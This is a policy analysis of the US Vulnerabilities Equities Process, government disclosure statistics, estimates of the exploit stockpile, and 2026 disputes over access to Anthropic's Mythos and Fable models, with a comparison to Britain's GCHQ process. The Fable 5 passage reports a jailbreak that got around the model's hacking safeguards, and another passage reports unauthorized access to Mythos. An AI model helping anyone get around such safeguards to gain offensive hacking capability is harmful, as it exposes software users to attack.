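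Software makers can also remove whole classes of flaws. Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes a program in which any request to the database could be a way in for attackers. Its developers changed the code so that every request had to go through one safe function, and an automatic check rejected anything else. This fixed thousands of flaws in a week or two and stopped programmers from putting them back. An agency that had kept one of those flaws would have lost it even if nobody else had found it. AI could reduce the work of such rewriting, although it is a much bigger job in old code that many other programs depend on.

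Home routers will probably be among the last products to benefit. A later RAND study of publicly catalogued flaws found that those in IT infrastructure, which probably includes routers, lasted about three years on average, longer than those in other software. Ablon and Bogart mention an old flaw that remained in many Linksys routers for years after newer code removed it, because the owners did not update their routers.

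An agency that keeps losing its exploits for Windows and Chrome may therefore come to rely more on products that few people scan or patch, such as home routers. Its flaws there would last longer, and a yearly rediscovery rate measured on browsers would overstate the risk that someone else finds them. But criminals and foreign agencies have the same reasons to search routers, and can do so once they get the same AI models. Families who own those routers would then be exposed to several attackers at once, with no manufacturer working on a patch.

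## Whether outsiders can check the government's disclosure record

Officials have long responded to accusations of hoarding by saying that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but outsiders have very little information to check that figure against. If the rate is as high for dangerous flaws as for trivial ones, critics of the VEP have exaggerated the problem.

### What the 91% covers

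The number comes from *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*, a question-and-answer page that the NSA posted on 30 October 2015. The agency wrote that it had historically released more than 91% of the flaws it discovered in products that had gone through its internal review and were made or used in the United States. The rest were flaws that the maker had fixed before the NSA got in touch or that the agency kept for national security reasons. The NSA did not say how many were in each group, so the share it kept on purpose could have been anywhere from near zero to nearly 9%.

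The NSA also left out the number of flaws, their severity and the years it was counting. "Historically" probably refers mostly to the years before 2014, when the agency reviewed flaws without involving other departments. If so, the 91% is weak evidence about the VEP. Journalists left out most of these limits when they repeated the number, as in Nextgov's headline *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015).

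The EFF, which was then suing for release of the VEP policy, pointed out that the NSA's 91% disclosure figure left out flaws the agency never put through its review. The agency also did not say whether it had used the flaws for spying before it disclosed them. On the day the NSA volunteered the figure, government lawyers told the court that releasing the blacked-out parts of the policy would seriously damage national security.

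*The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) reports that a senior NSA official later explained that the retained share also excluded trivial flaws and flaws in software that the maker no longer updates. The count never included flaws in products that Americans neither make nor use. The Shadow Brokers' first leak included several such flaws in a Chinese firewall, and Healey thought it understandable that the NSA had kept them.

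A year earlier, the NSA's director, Admiral Rogers, had made a stronger claim at Stanford University, saying that the agency shared the greatest number of the flaws it found "by orders of magnitude", according to a timeline in Healey (2016). Ninety-one to nine is about ten to one, which is only one order of magnitude. Both statements could be true if makers had already fixed most of the 9%, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether they had.

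### Two agencies with the same rate

Suppose two agencies each review 100 flaws in a year. For each agency, 85 of the flaws are minor, and criminals who found one could do about $1 million of damage. The other 15 are serious and could each lead to $100 million of damage. Both agencies disclose 91 flaws and keep nine secret, but one keeps only minor flaws and the other keeps only serious ones.

| | Agency that keeps minor flaws | Agency that keeps serious flaws |
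|---|---|---|
| Minor flaws disclosed | 76 of 85 | 85 of 85 |
| Serious flaws disclosed | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall disclosure rate | 91% | 91% |
| Possible damage from the flaws it keeps | $9 million | $900 million |

The 91% figure is consistent with either picture, but there is some reason to expect a real agency to resemble the one on the right. A flaw that works over the internet against a common product is valuable to spies for the same reasons it is valuable to criminals, while an agency loses almost nothing by reporting a flaw it has no use for. On the other hand, the NSA disclosed the serious Windows flaw of 2020, and its own hackers have sometimes wanted to report the most dangerous flaws.

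Delay doesn't affect the rate either, so the NSA's belated warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue would presumably count as a disclosure. Flaws exempt from review could matter even more. If each agency in the example had kept another 50 of them, it would have disclosed 91 out of 150 flaws, or 61%.

### One page from the intelligence director

Congress tried to get regular figures through the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. The provision is in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report each year. Besides the number of exempt flaws, the report must give the number that agencies submitted to the VEP and the number they disclosed to each maker or to the public. An unclassified appendix must give the total number disclosed and how many of those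 are known to have been patched. In 2022 Congress required the appendix to be published.

The public cannot calculate a disclosure rate from the appendix, because it need not include the number of flaws submitted. The law does not require even the classified report to state how severe the flaws were or how long disclosure was delayed.

Only the appendix for fiscal year 2023 appears to have come out so far. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, published it after receiving it in the last days of the Biden administration. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 on first submission and ten after reconsidering cases from earlier years. Zero Day reports that appendices should exist going back to 2018.

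Those 39 disclosures are compatible with almost any policy. The 29 new flaws disclosed would be 91% of the year's submissions if agencies submitted 32, but only 50% if they submitted 58. The appendix does not show how long the government had held the ten older flaws or why it disclosed them. Katie Moussouris told Zero Day that at every earlier review the board must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. If the board changed its mind because somebody else had started exploiting the flaws, that would be direct evidence about rediscovery, which RAND and Harvard could only estimate from indirect data.

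The second figure the law requires is the number of patched flaws, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote was "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. The VEP charter requires the agency that disclosed a flaw to follow the maker's progress, so either the agencies are not doing so or nobody adds up the results. Somebody with the list of 39 flaws could probably find most of the patches in public records within a few days. The number matters because, as Lawfare argued, disclosing a flaw that never gets patched does net harm, since the government gives up some intelligence and nobody is safer.

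The figures are also old. Agencies may now be submitting far more flaws than in 2023. Epoch AI found that after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws entering the public catalogue rose to more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The policy may have shifted too. Healey told Zero Day that the Trump administration could easily decide that the government had been disclosing too much and make secrecy the default.

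### Healey's estimate of the stock

In 2016, Jason Healey and a class of graduate students at Columbia University produced the best-known outside estimate of how many flaws the government holds. They concluded, with moderate confidence, that the United States had dozens of zero-days. Healey had expected hundreds and told an audience of hackers that he "was shocked", according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016).

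For the years before 2014, Healey's estimate is based largely on the NSA's budget for buying flaws, which was $25.1 million according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Healey thought this would pay for 50 to 250 flaws a year, which implies a price of $100,000 to $500,000 each. However, the timeline in the same article gives a range of 100 to 625. He assumed that the NSA discovered about as many flaws as it bought and that the FBI and CIA together bought a similar number, for a total of roughly 150 to 750 a year. If agencies kept 9% of these, they added 14 to 68 a year to their stockpiles, which fits Healey's conclusion that they kept dozens.

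It is doubtful that the 91% disclosure rate applies to flaws that an agency has paid for. It would be strange to spend $25 million on buying flaws covertly and then report nine out of ten to the makers. If the NSA kept every flaw it bought, purchases alone added 50 to 250 a year to its stockpile. Healey considered a figure in the low hundreds possible but not probable.

Healey had high confidence that from 2014 onwards the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year. His main evidence was a White House leak that the government had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept about two. A former NSC official who had worked on the VEP later cited the number in his articles, which Healey took as a good but imperfect sign that it was right. Researchers had also caught only 40 or 54 zero-days in use worldwide in 2015, depending on who counted, and Healey thought they would have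 caught more if several governments were each keeping hundreds. That inference is shaky, because a carefully used exploit can go unnoticed for years.

To estimate the total stock from yearly additions, Healey assumed that agencies used up about half their flaws each year, that others found a quarter, and that an unused flaw had a half-life of about 12 months. Under these assumptions, he found it difficult to reach a stock much above 50 or 60. He excluded military and other non-commercial systems, foreign products, and exploits for flaws that were already public.

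The result depends on how long flaws last. If agencies added 36 flaws a year from 2001 to 2013 and five a year from 2014 to 2016, and lost half the stock every year, they would have about 18 left at the end of 2016. They would have about 160 if they lost only 13.5% a year, the rate implied by the average life that RAND found in 2017. RAND's rate may be too low for an agency that uses its exploits often, but EternalBlue kept working through more than five years of use.

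The ten old flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023 provide another rough check on the size of the stock. If the board had kept only two flaws a year from 2014 to 2022, it would have added 18, and the ten disclosed would equal more than half of that. Keeping seven or eight a year, which is still in single digits, seems more plausible. So "dozens" was a reasonable estimate in 2016, and a stock of 100 or 200 would not have been surprising. Nobody outside government has a comparable basis for estimating the stock now that the NSA can search for flaws with AI.

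### The iPhone that never went to review

In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help it get into the iPhone 5c of Syed Farook, one of the San Bernardino shooters. It then announced that it had got in without Apple, using a method bought from an outside party. Unnamed sources told reporters that the seller was a foreign company, according to Fortune (2016).

Apple wanted to know how the method worked. On 27 April 2016 Amy Hess, the FBI's head of science and technology, said that the bureau could not submit it to the VEP because it had bought the use of the method but not the rights to technical details about it. The board, she said, could not do its job "without sufficient detail about the nature and extent of a vulnerability" (GBH, 2016). James Comey, the FBI's director, said that the bureau had limited the purchase in this way to save money. He had suggested that the price was more than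 $1 million, according to PBS, while Healey refers to reports of a six-figure sum.

This is a fair excuse for a single phone, because Apple could not have fixed anything without the details, and a seller that expected to lose its product might have refused the sale. But Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Healey that the FBI should have submitted the method, because the process exists to give individual and collective security equal weight. Healey warned that any agency could use the same arrangement to avoid review of a flaw that endangered the whole economy.

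The arrangement also leaves a gap in the statistics. A flaw bought under a non-disclosure agreement is at least included in the exempt total that the intelligence committees receive. An agency that buys a sealed tool can truthfully say it doesn't know what the flaw is, and it is unclear whether the agency would have to list the tool. The FBI's iPhone method could therefore be missing from the counts of disclosed, retained and exempt flaws, although the government paid for it and used it.

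When a reporter from The Intercept asked the FBI's general counsel, Jim Baker, whether the VEP covered flaws the government had bought, Baker called it a legitimate question and promised to take it back to the bureau. His office later referred the reporter to the White House, which declined to comment.

### What Congress and inspectors general can see

The intelligence committees, unlike the public, can estimate how many flaws the board kept by subtracting the number disclosed from the number submitted and allowing for cases still open. They also receive reports on who in each intelligence agency decides whether a flaw must go to the VEP, and how they decide. The law lets the director skip the yearly report if the White House has already sent Congress the same information under the charter.

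Senator Wyden's office does not think this is enough for proper oversight. An aide told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how often the board is unanimous, how often the hacking agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions follow an appeal. The law does not require those figures in the classified report either. Committee members can ask for them in private, but a member who learned something alarming would have trouble explaining it to voters.

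Inspectors general can examine individual cases, which yearly totals don't show. In the *Semiannual Report to Congress* for the six months to March 2024, the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had not refused, delayed or restricted the office's access to records. An earlier summary from NSA OIG (2023) lists an audit of the agency's "internal response to software vulnerabilities", but that audit seems to concern how the NSA protects its own computers. No inspector general appears to have published a review of the VEP, perhaps partly because each one covers a single department and a VEP case passes through several.

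Auditors would do better to start with the exploits that agencies use and the contracts under which they bought them, because the VEP's files cover only the flaws that agencies submitted. They could pick 50 exploits at random and trace when the agency got each flaw, when it first used it, and whether the board had approved keeping it or somebody had recorded an exemption. If five of the 50 had neither an approval nor a recorded exemption, the auditors could report that publicly without naming any product.

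Outsiders would need security clearances and enough hacking experience to question what an agency tells them. Healey suggested including retired industry experts and academics in a review of the process, since they can hold clearances without working for a competitor of the companies concerned.

Such people could also settle cases that outsiders can only argue about. Healey cites news reports that the NSA had known for three years that someone had compromised its tools for attacking Cisco equipment. The agency didn't warn Cisco, but watched for signs that foreign spies or criminals were using the tools, and saw none. That could be negligence or a sensible precaution that worked, and an auditor could judge which by seeing how much of the internet the NSA was watching. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process and Threat Modeling* complains that people without a clearance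 have to rely on assurances that the officials in charge are good people.

### The figures an outsider would need

Four yearly figures would be enough for a rough test of whether the government favours disclosure as the charter requires.

| Figure | What it would add | Form that protects operations |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws decided, disclosed and kept | A real disclosure rate | Exact totals, or ranges if the numbers are small |
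| The same three numbers for serious flaws only | Whether the agencies keep the worst ones | Totals over three years |
| Flaws and sealed tools left out of review | How much the rate omits | One total, without categories |
| Time from discovery to disclosure, and how many flaws agencies used first | Whether disclosure comes only after the government has finished with a flaw | Typical time in public; exact number used only to the committees |

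The table omits the number of patched flaws because that number shows whether disclosure helped, not whether the government prefers to disclose. The board's votes would be interesting, but the test does not depend on them.

Publishing overall totals would reveal little. If a foreign ministry learned that the United States had kept seven flaws secret last year, it would still not know which of its programs to replace. A sudden jump from seven to 70 might reveal that an AI model had given the NSA a new ability, but publishing ranges instead of exact totals would make such a jump harder to detect. Healey recommended publishing the number of flaws reviewed and the number retained, or at least the number of meetings and which agencies attended, but attendance figures would not show what the board decided.

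The figures for serious flaws would distinguish the two agencies in the earlier example, since one disclosed all 15 and the other only six. The definition of "serious" would need to be fixed in advance, or an agency could classify the exploits it most wants to keep as minor. One possible definition is any flaw that lets an attacker on the internet, without a password, take over a product with more than a million American users. If the board keeps only one or two such flaws a year, publishing a three-year total would avoid revealing exactly when it got them.

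The total for exempt flaws is harder to publish because the rules for some exemptions are in the charter's classified annex. But a single number would not reveal those rules or which governments and sellers the agreements involve. The total would have to include tools like the FBI's, so an agency that cannot count flaws would have to count contracts instead.

Information about the government's use of flaws before disclosing them is the most sensitive. If the government announced that it had exploited nearly all the flaws it later reported, every target would have reason to search its old network records whenever a software maker credited the NSA with finding a flaw, as Microsoft did in 2020. In the public appendix, the government could state only whether the share exploited before disclosure was above or below half. Healey proposes barring agencies from using a flaw until the board has approved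 keeping it. This would remove part of the problem, because flaws disclosed on first review would never have been used.

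## Whether hacking interests have shaped AI access so far

An agency that keeps exploits has a reason to want some software makers to get AI models late. No public case shows that the US government has acted on that reason. Proving it would require evidence that a company asked for a model and that officials delayed its access to protect a flaw the government had retained. The government did oppose, delay and cut off access to models several times in 2026, but most of what the public knows about its reasons comes from anonymous sources.

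### The April dispute over 70 more organisations

By late April 2026, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, most of them through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic wanted to add about 70 more companies. The White House opposed this, according to a Wall Street Journal story that AFP summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. Officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the added companies without hindering the government's own use of the model.

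Security was a worry because Anthropic had said earlier that week that it was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had got into Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that the White House adviser David Sacks and others thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The company had signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more, but it would take time to arrive.

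"Compute is not a constraint," an Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was discussing with the government how to bring in more parties. Anthropic wants customers, so it has reason to say this whether or not it is true. But the officials published no estimate of how much capacity the newcomers would use.

Nobody has published the names of the 70 companies either, so it is unclear how many exploits keeping them out would have protected. It might have protected many if the companies included several makers of routers and phones, but few if they were mostly banks and power companies, which could not have written the patches.

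Some weeks later Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* reports that the company announced on 2 June that it had added 150 organisations. The government's resistance therefore delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most, and the final list was longer than the one it had opposed. A five-week delay matters, given how many bugs Mythos Preview found in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone, but it would be short for an agency that hoped to use an exploit for years.

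The Washington Post reported that Anthropic also told officials that about 50 organisations beyond the 111 had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic quickly did so. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

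This appears to be the only publicly known case in which the government got one particular organisation removed. The suspected link to China would have been reason enough. The NSA could also have preferred to leave the company's network unexamined, since telephone companies are obvious targets for an eavesdropping agency, but nothing in the reporting supports that.

### Which agencies had the model

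During this period, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in early 2026, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

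The NSA, which is part of that department, was using Mythos Preview by April anyway, two people told Axios. One of them said others in the department were using it too. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing the model. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, was among the officials trying to get the model for more civilian agencies.

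Two sources told Axios on 21 April that CISA did not have the model, though Anthropic had briefed the agency on what it could do. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) cites a US official and a second person who said CISA got full access only in early June, about two months after the launch. Even then, the White House had not set clear rules for how CISA should use the model. So the civilian defenders had less access than the NSA for about two months. All the sources are unnamed, but the two reports agree, and CISA disputed neither when reporters asked.

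CISA's lack of access to Mythos Preview may have more ordinary explanations than a government putting attack before defence. Besides losing staff, CISA had no permanent director and had not replaced its chief AI officer. A person familiar with Trump's thinking said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Keeping the model from CISA would also have been a poor way to protect an exploit, because Apple and Microsoft already had the model and could patch their own products, while CISA mostly advises others on patching theirs.

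The delay still matters to the argument about gatekeepers. If early access to a new tool depends on an agency's influence, money and staff, the NSA will usually get it before CISA, even if nobody intends to favour hacking.

### Reports that the NSA was using Mythos to hack

In early June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), the report relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers helped with live operations or only helped set up and adapt the model.

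*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA first ran Mythos on its own systems, then tested it on Microsoft systems, and only later began to explore offensive uses. The Microsoft tests could serve defense or offense, since the government and its targets both run Microsoft products.

Taken together, the reports make it likely that the NSA was at least preparing to hack with Mythos. They do not establish that it had broken into anything with the model by June, or that it kept anyone else from having it. They do give some weight to the April story about computing power. If officials wanted to reserve capacity for the government, and the government's users included an agency that hacks, then an interest in hacking may have slowed other people's access even if no exploit was at stake. That inference depends on several steps and on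 unnamed sources, and in April the NSA may have been using the model only for defence.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to block hacking requests. Mythos 5, the same model without some of those safeguards, was for Glasswing members. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found what they described as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

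The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m., a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the models under export controls. Foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, could not use them without a licence, even inside the United States. The company had no good way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

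The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Sacks publicly gave one the next day, writing that the government had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it, according to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

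Unnamed sources gave further reasons for the controls. One official told Axios that the model had to stay restricted until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the controls.

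In some of these accounts, the NSA was involved. White House officials asked the agency to help review the jailbreak, and it replied that users could strip away Fable's safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The newspaper disclosed that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is Amazon's executive chairman. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. The Post's report and the source's account could both be true if the NSA had been losing the argument until Amazon called. When House members asked Kessler who had done the analysis, he named the Commerce Department's testing centre, not the NSA.

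Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

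This episode is the year's most suggestive evidence that the NSA is guarding its exploits, but some details fit that suspicion less well. The agency depends on unpatched software and reportedly pushed for limits on the model, and the order was prompted by the model finding flaws when someone asked it to repair code. However, the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so companies that still had Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it to search their products for flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do everything in the demonstration, also stayed on sale.

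The controls were also poorly suited to protecting the government's exploits. As written, they barred foreigners but let American companies use the models. Microsoft could in principle have kept using Mythos 5 to fix Windows, and its patches would have reached all Windows users, including foreign ministries. Only exploits for foreign companies' products would have gained much protection. Anthropic already kept its models out of China, so the additional companies shut out were mostly in allied or neutral countries.

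The government's stated wish to harden its own systems is easier to believe. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a controlled test of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Even if the official is right, the government had reason to want time for repairs. But hospitals and banks wanted time too, and their security teams lost Mythos 5 that evening along with everyone else.

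The NSA was among those affected. Two people told Defense One that some of its analysts learned later in June that they would lose Mythos 5, although the agency may have kept earlier versions. Its test teams had permission to use the model only through Project Glasswing. The loss is weak evidence about whether the NSA engineered the order for its own benefit, because the controls were aimed at foreigners and officials may not have expected Anthropic to shut off its American users.

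### From a short list to wider access

Lutnick first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, when he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which the company described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Also on 26 June, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would first offer its new model GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved.

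For a few days, the government formally decided which companies could use the strongest cyber model on the market. If officials had wanted to keep it from a particular router maker, this was their best chance. The short list of approved companies is not public. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, so a company left off the list was legally barred for at most a few days longer than those on it. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

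In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back. Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reports, but he did not say which interests. Kessler was blunter in July, telling the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route in the executive order.

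In August, officials told the largest developers that before a release the government would check whether anyone could use the new model to make biological weapons or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons, according to a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). These checks all concern misuse, and none would identify a company that might fix too many flaws. However, officials would be unlikely to announce a check of that kind.

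Access for allies has been less steady. The June expansion of Glasswing brought in organisations from more than 15 countries. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* (IBTimes UK) reports that ten days later the export controls cut off allied governments, including the closest intelligence partners of the United States, and surprised them. By November, allies were gaining access again. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the alliance's operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with the company's help. An American agency guarding its exploits would have some reason to dislike this, because each ally with such a model may find the same flaws and report them. The agency would also have reason to welcome it, because the models could help allies protect the American secrets they hold from foreign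 spies.

### Four explanations compared

The table sets out four explanations for the government's decisions. They can overlap, and different officials may have acted for different reasons.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Events that fit | Events that fit badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting retained flaws | Officials keep models from makers of products that agencies exploit, and prefer users who cannot write patches | NSA's reported push for controls; April opposition, if the 70 included software makers | Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft had Mythos Preview from the start; approval of 111 organisations |
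| Fear of misuse | Officials act after leaks, jailbreaks or suspected foreign links, and relax once they trust the safeguards | April opposition; removal of the Korean company; June order and its relaxation; limits on GPT-5.6 | A 90-minute deadline over minor, known flaws; CISA's two-month wait |
| Scarce computing | Officials resist new users until capacity grows, and put government use first | April opposition; approval of a longer list later, if capacity had grown | June order, which turned on nationality; limits on GPT-5.6 |
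| Dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon | Officials treat Anthropic worse than its rivals, and the military avoids its models | Supply-chain label; June controls on Anthropic alone | NSA's use of Mythos; approval of 111 organisations; limits on GPT-5.6 |

Fear of misuse explains more about the restrictions than any other motive. Each restriction followed a specific scare, and the White House had little reason to invent the April scare, which Anthropic itself was investigating. Fear of misuse does not explain why the government moved so fast in June over such a modest demonstration, but Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may partly explain it. In April the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that "an ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, and officials who distrust a company are less likely to accept its word that a jailbreak is harmless. Sacks denied that the quarrel played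 any part. An official also told Axios that rival models had not faced controls because they did not reach the level of Mythos. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government came to treat other strong models with similar caution.

A shortage of computing capacity explains only what happened in April, and even that explanation is not very firm. Either Anthropic found enough capacity within weeks for more newcomers than it had first proposed, or capacity had never been the main obstacle.

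The case that agencies' interest in keeping flaws has shaped AI access rests mostly on motive. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article, argues that intelligence agencies' sources will "go dark" as companies patch the flaws that models like Mythos find. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected "a real equity conversation" about flaws that exist in both enemy and American networks, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026). Both are predictions from the first weeks after the model appeared, and neither is about a decision on access. The motive may also be weaker than it seems. A forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, notes that the flaws Mythos finds may overlap little with the most valuable ones people have found, and that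 an agency expecting a powerful AI tool of its own may care less about the flaws it has already stockpiled.

The list of first users is good evidence against a general policy of keeping AI from software makers. Microsoft and Cisco, whose products had been attacked with tools stolen from the NSA, were among the launch partners. Anthropic chose the other 40 or so organisations in consultation with US security agencies, so those agencies had an early chance to object to any software makers they would rather keep waiting. No one has said that they did. The list is weaker evidence about smaller companies, because turning away an obscure router maker would not have caused the outcry that turning away Microsoft would have.

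No public evidence shows that the government has refused or delayed anyone's access in order to protect an exploit. How reassuring this is depends on how likely such a case would be to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 20% chance that it has happened at least once, and a 10% chance that the public would have heard of it by now if it had. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 18%. If they think there is a 50% chance that the public would have heard, the estimate falls to about 11%. The June affair leaked within hours, but it involved hundreds of millions of users and a company with strong reason to complain. If an official quietly moved a router maker down a list, reporters would have much less evidence to find.

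Anthropic could supply part of the missing evidence. It knows which 70 companies it proposed in April, which of them were on the later list of 111, and when each one got the model. If it published each company's type and the date it got the model, outsiders could check whether companies that write software waited longer than companies that only use it. They still could not match the delays to particular exploits, because only the government knows which flaws it holds.

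## How Britain, China and the European Union handle the same conflict

In Britain, a watchdog led by a former senior judge can inspect the signals agency's decisions about flaws. China and the European Union (EU) require software makers to report flaws to the authorities. The three systems differ in who learns of a flaw, who decides what happens to it, who checks that decision, and what the public finds out.

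### Three panels inside GCHQ

GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, published its Equities Process in November 2018, a year and two weeks after the White House released the VEP charter, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*. GCHQ both eavesdrops and, through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps British organisations defend themselves. In the announcement, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process*, GCHQ acknowledged that it keeps some flaws secret when it thinks secrecy serves national security better than disclosure.

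The watchdog, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), describes three bodies in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence agencies. A senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, chairs the Equity Board, which brings in other departments as required. The chair answers to the NCSC's chief executive, who chairs the Equities Oversight Committee. That committee checks that the process is working and can take over cases from the board. In exceptional cases, the published process lets the chief executive refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary.

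British defenders therefore have more control than American ones, since the NSA's defenders probably share a single vote with its hackers. But the NCSC's chief executive works for an agency whose director is also responsible for hacking. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that the decision-makers seemed to come almost entirely from the intelligence agencies. The UK's published text does not name the other departments that may attend.

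Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that making the NCSC independent would leave Britain less secure. The intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, but the NCSC would be less likely to see them or have a say. This is a good reason not to separate the NCSC without other changes, but a weaker one if a law also forces the agencies to submit their flaws to an outside board, as the PATCH Act would have done in the United States. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that the British process was not set out in legislation.

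GCHQ's default is to disclose a flaw. To keep one secret, it needs a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Levy said in ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* that GCHQ might also keep a flaw secret because disclosure could make the product's users less safe. The VEP charter allows the same argument. GCHQ reviews each decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

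The process exempts flaws that outsiders report to the NCSC, which promises to disclose them, Townsend reports in SecurityWeek. A British bank that reports a router flaw therefore has a public assurance that GCHQ will not suppress the report. The US government has given no such assurance about Gold Eagle. But the British promise does not stop GCHQ's hackers from using the flaw while the maker works on a patch.

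GCHQ's published process also exempts flaws in products that their makers no longer support, and flaws that an allied service shared after putting them through a similar review. The second exemption could matter a good deal because GCHQ and the NSA work closely together. If the American board decided to keep a router flaw and the NSA then gave it to GCHQ, the British panels might never consider the risk to British households, which the Americans had little reason to take into account.

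### What the inspectors found

IPCO began reviewing the process at the request of GCHQ's director. Its inspectors visited twice in 2019 and observed an Equity Board meeting. IPCO found that GCHQ decided individual cases carefully, but questioned how far it assessed their combined risk over time.

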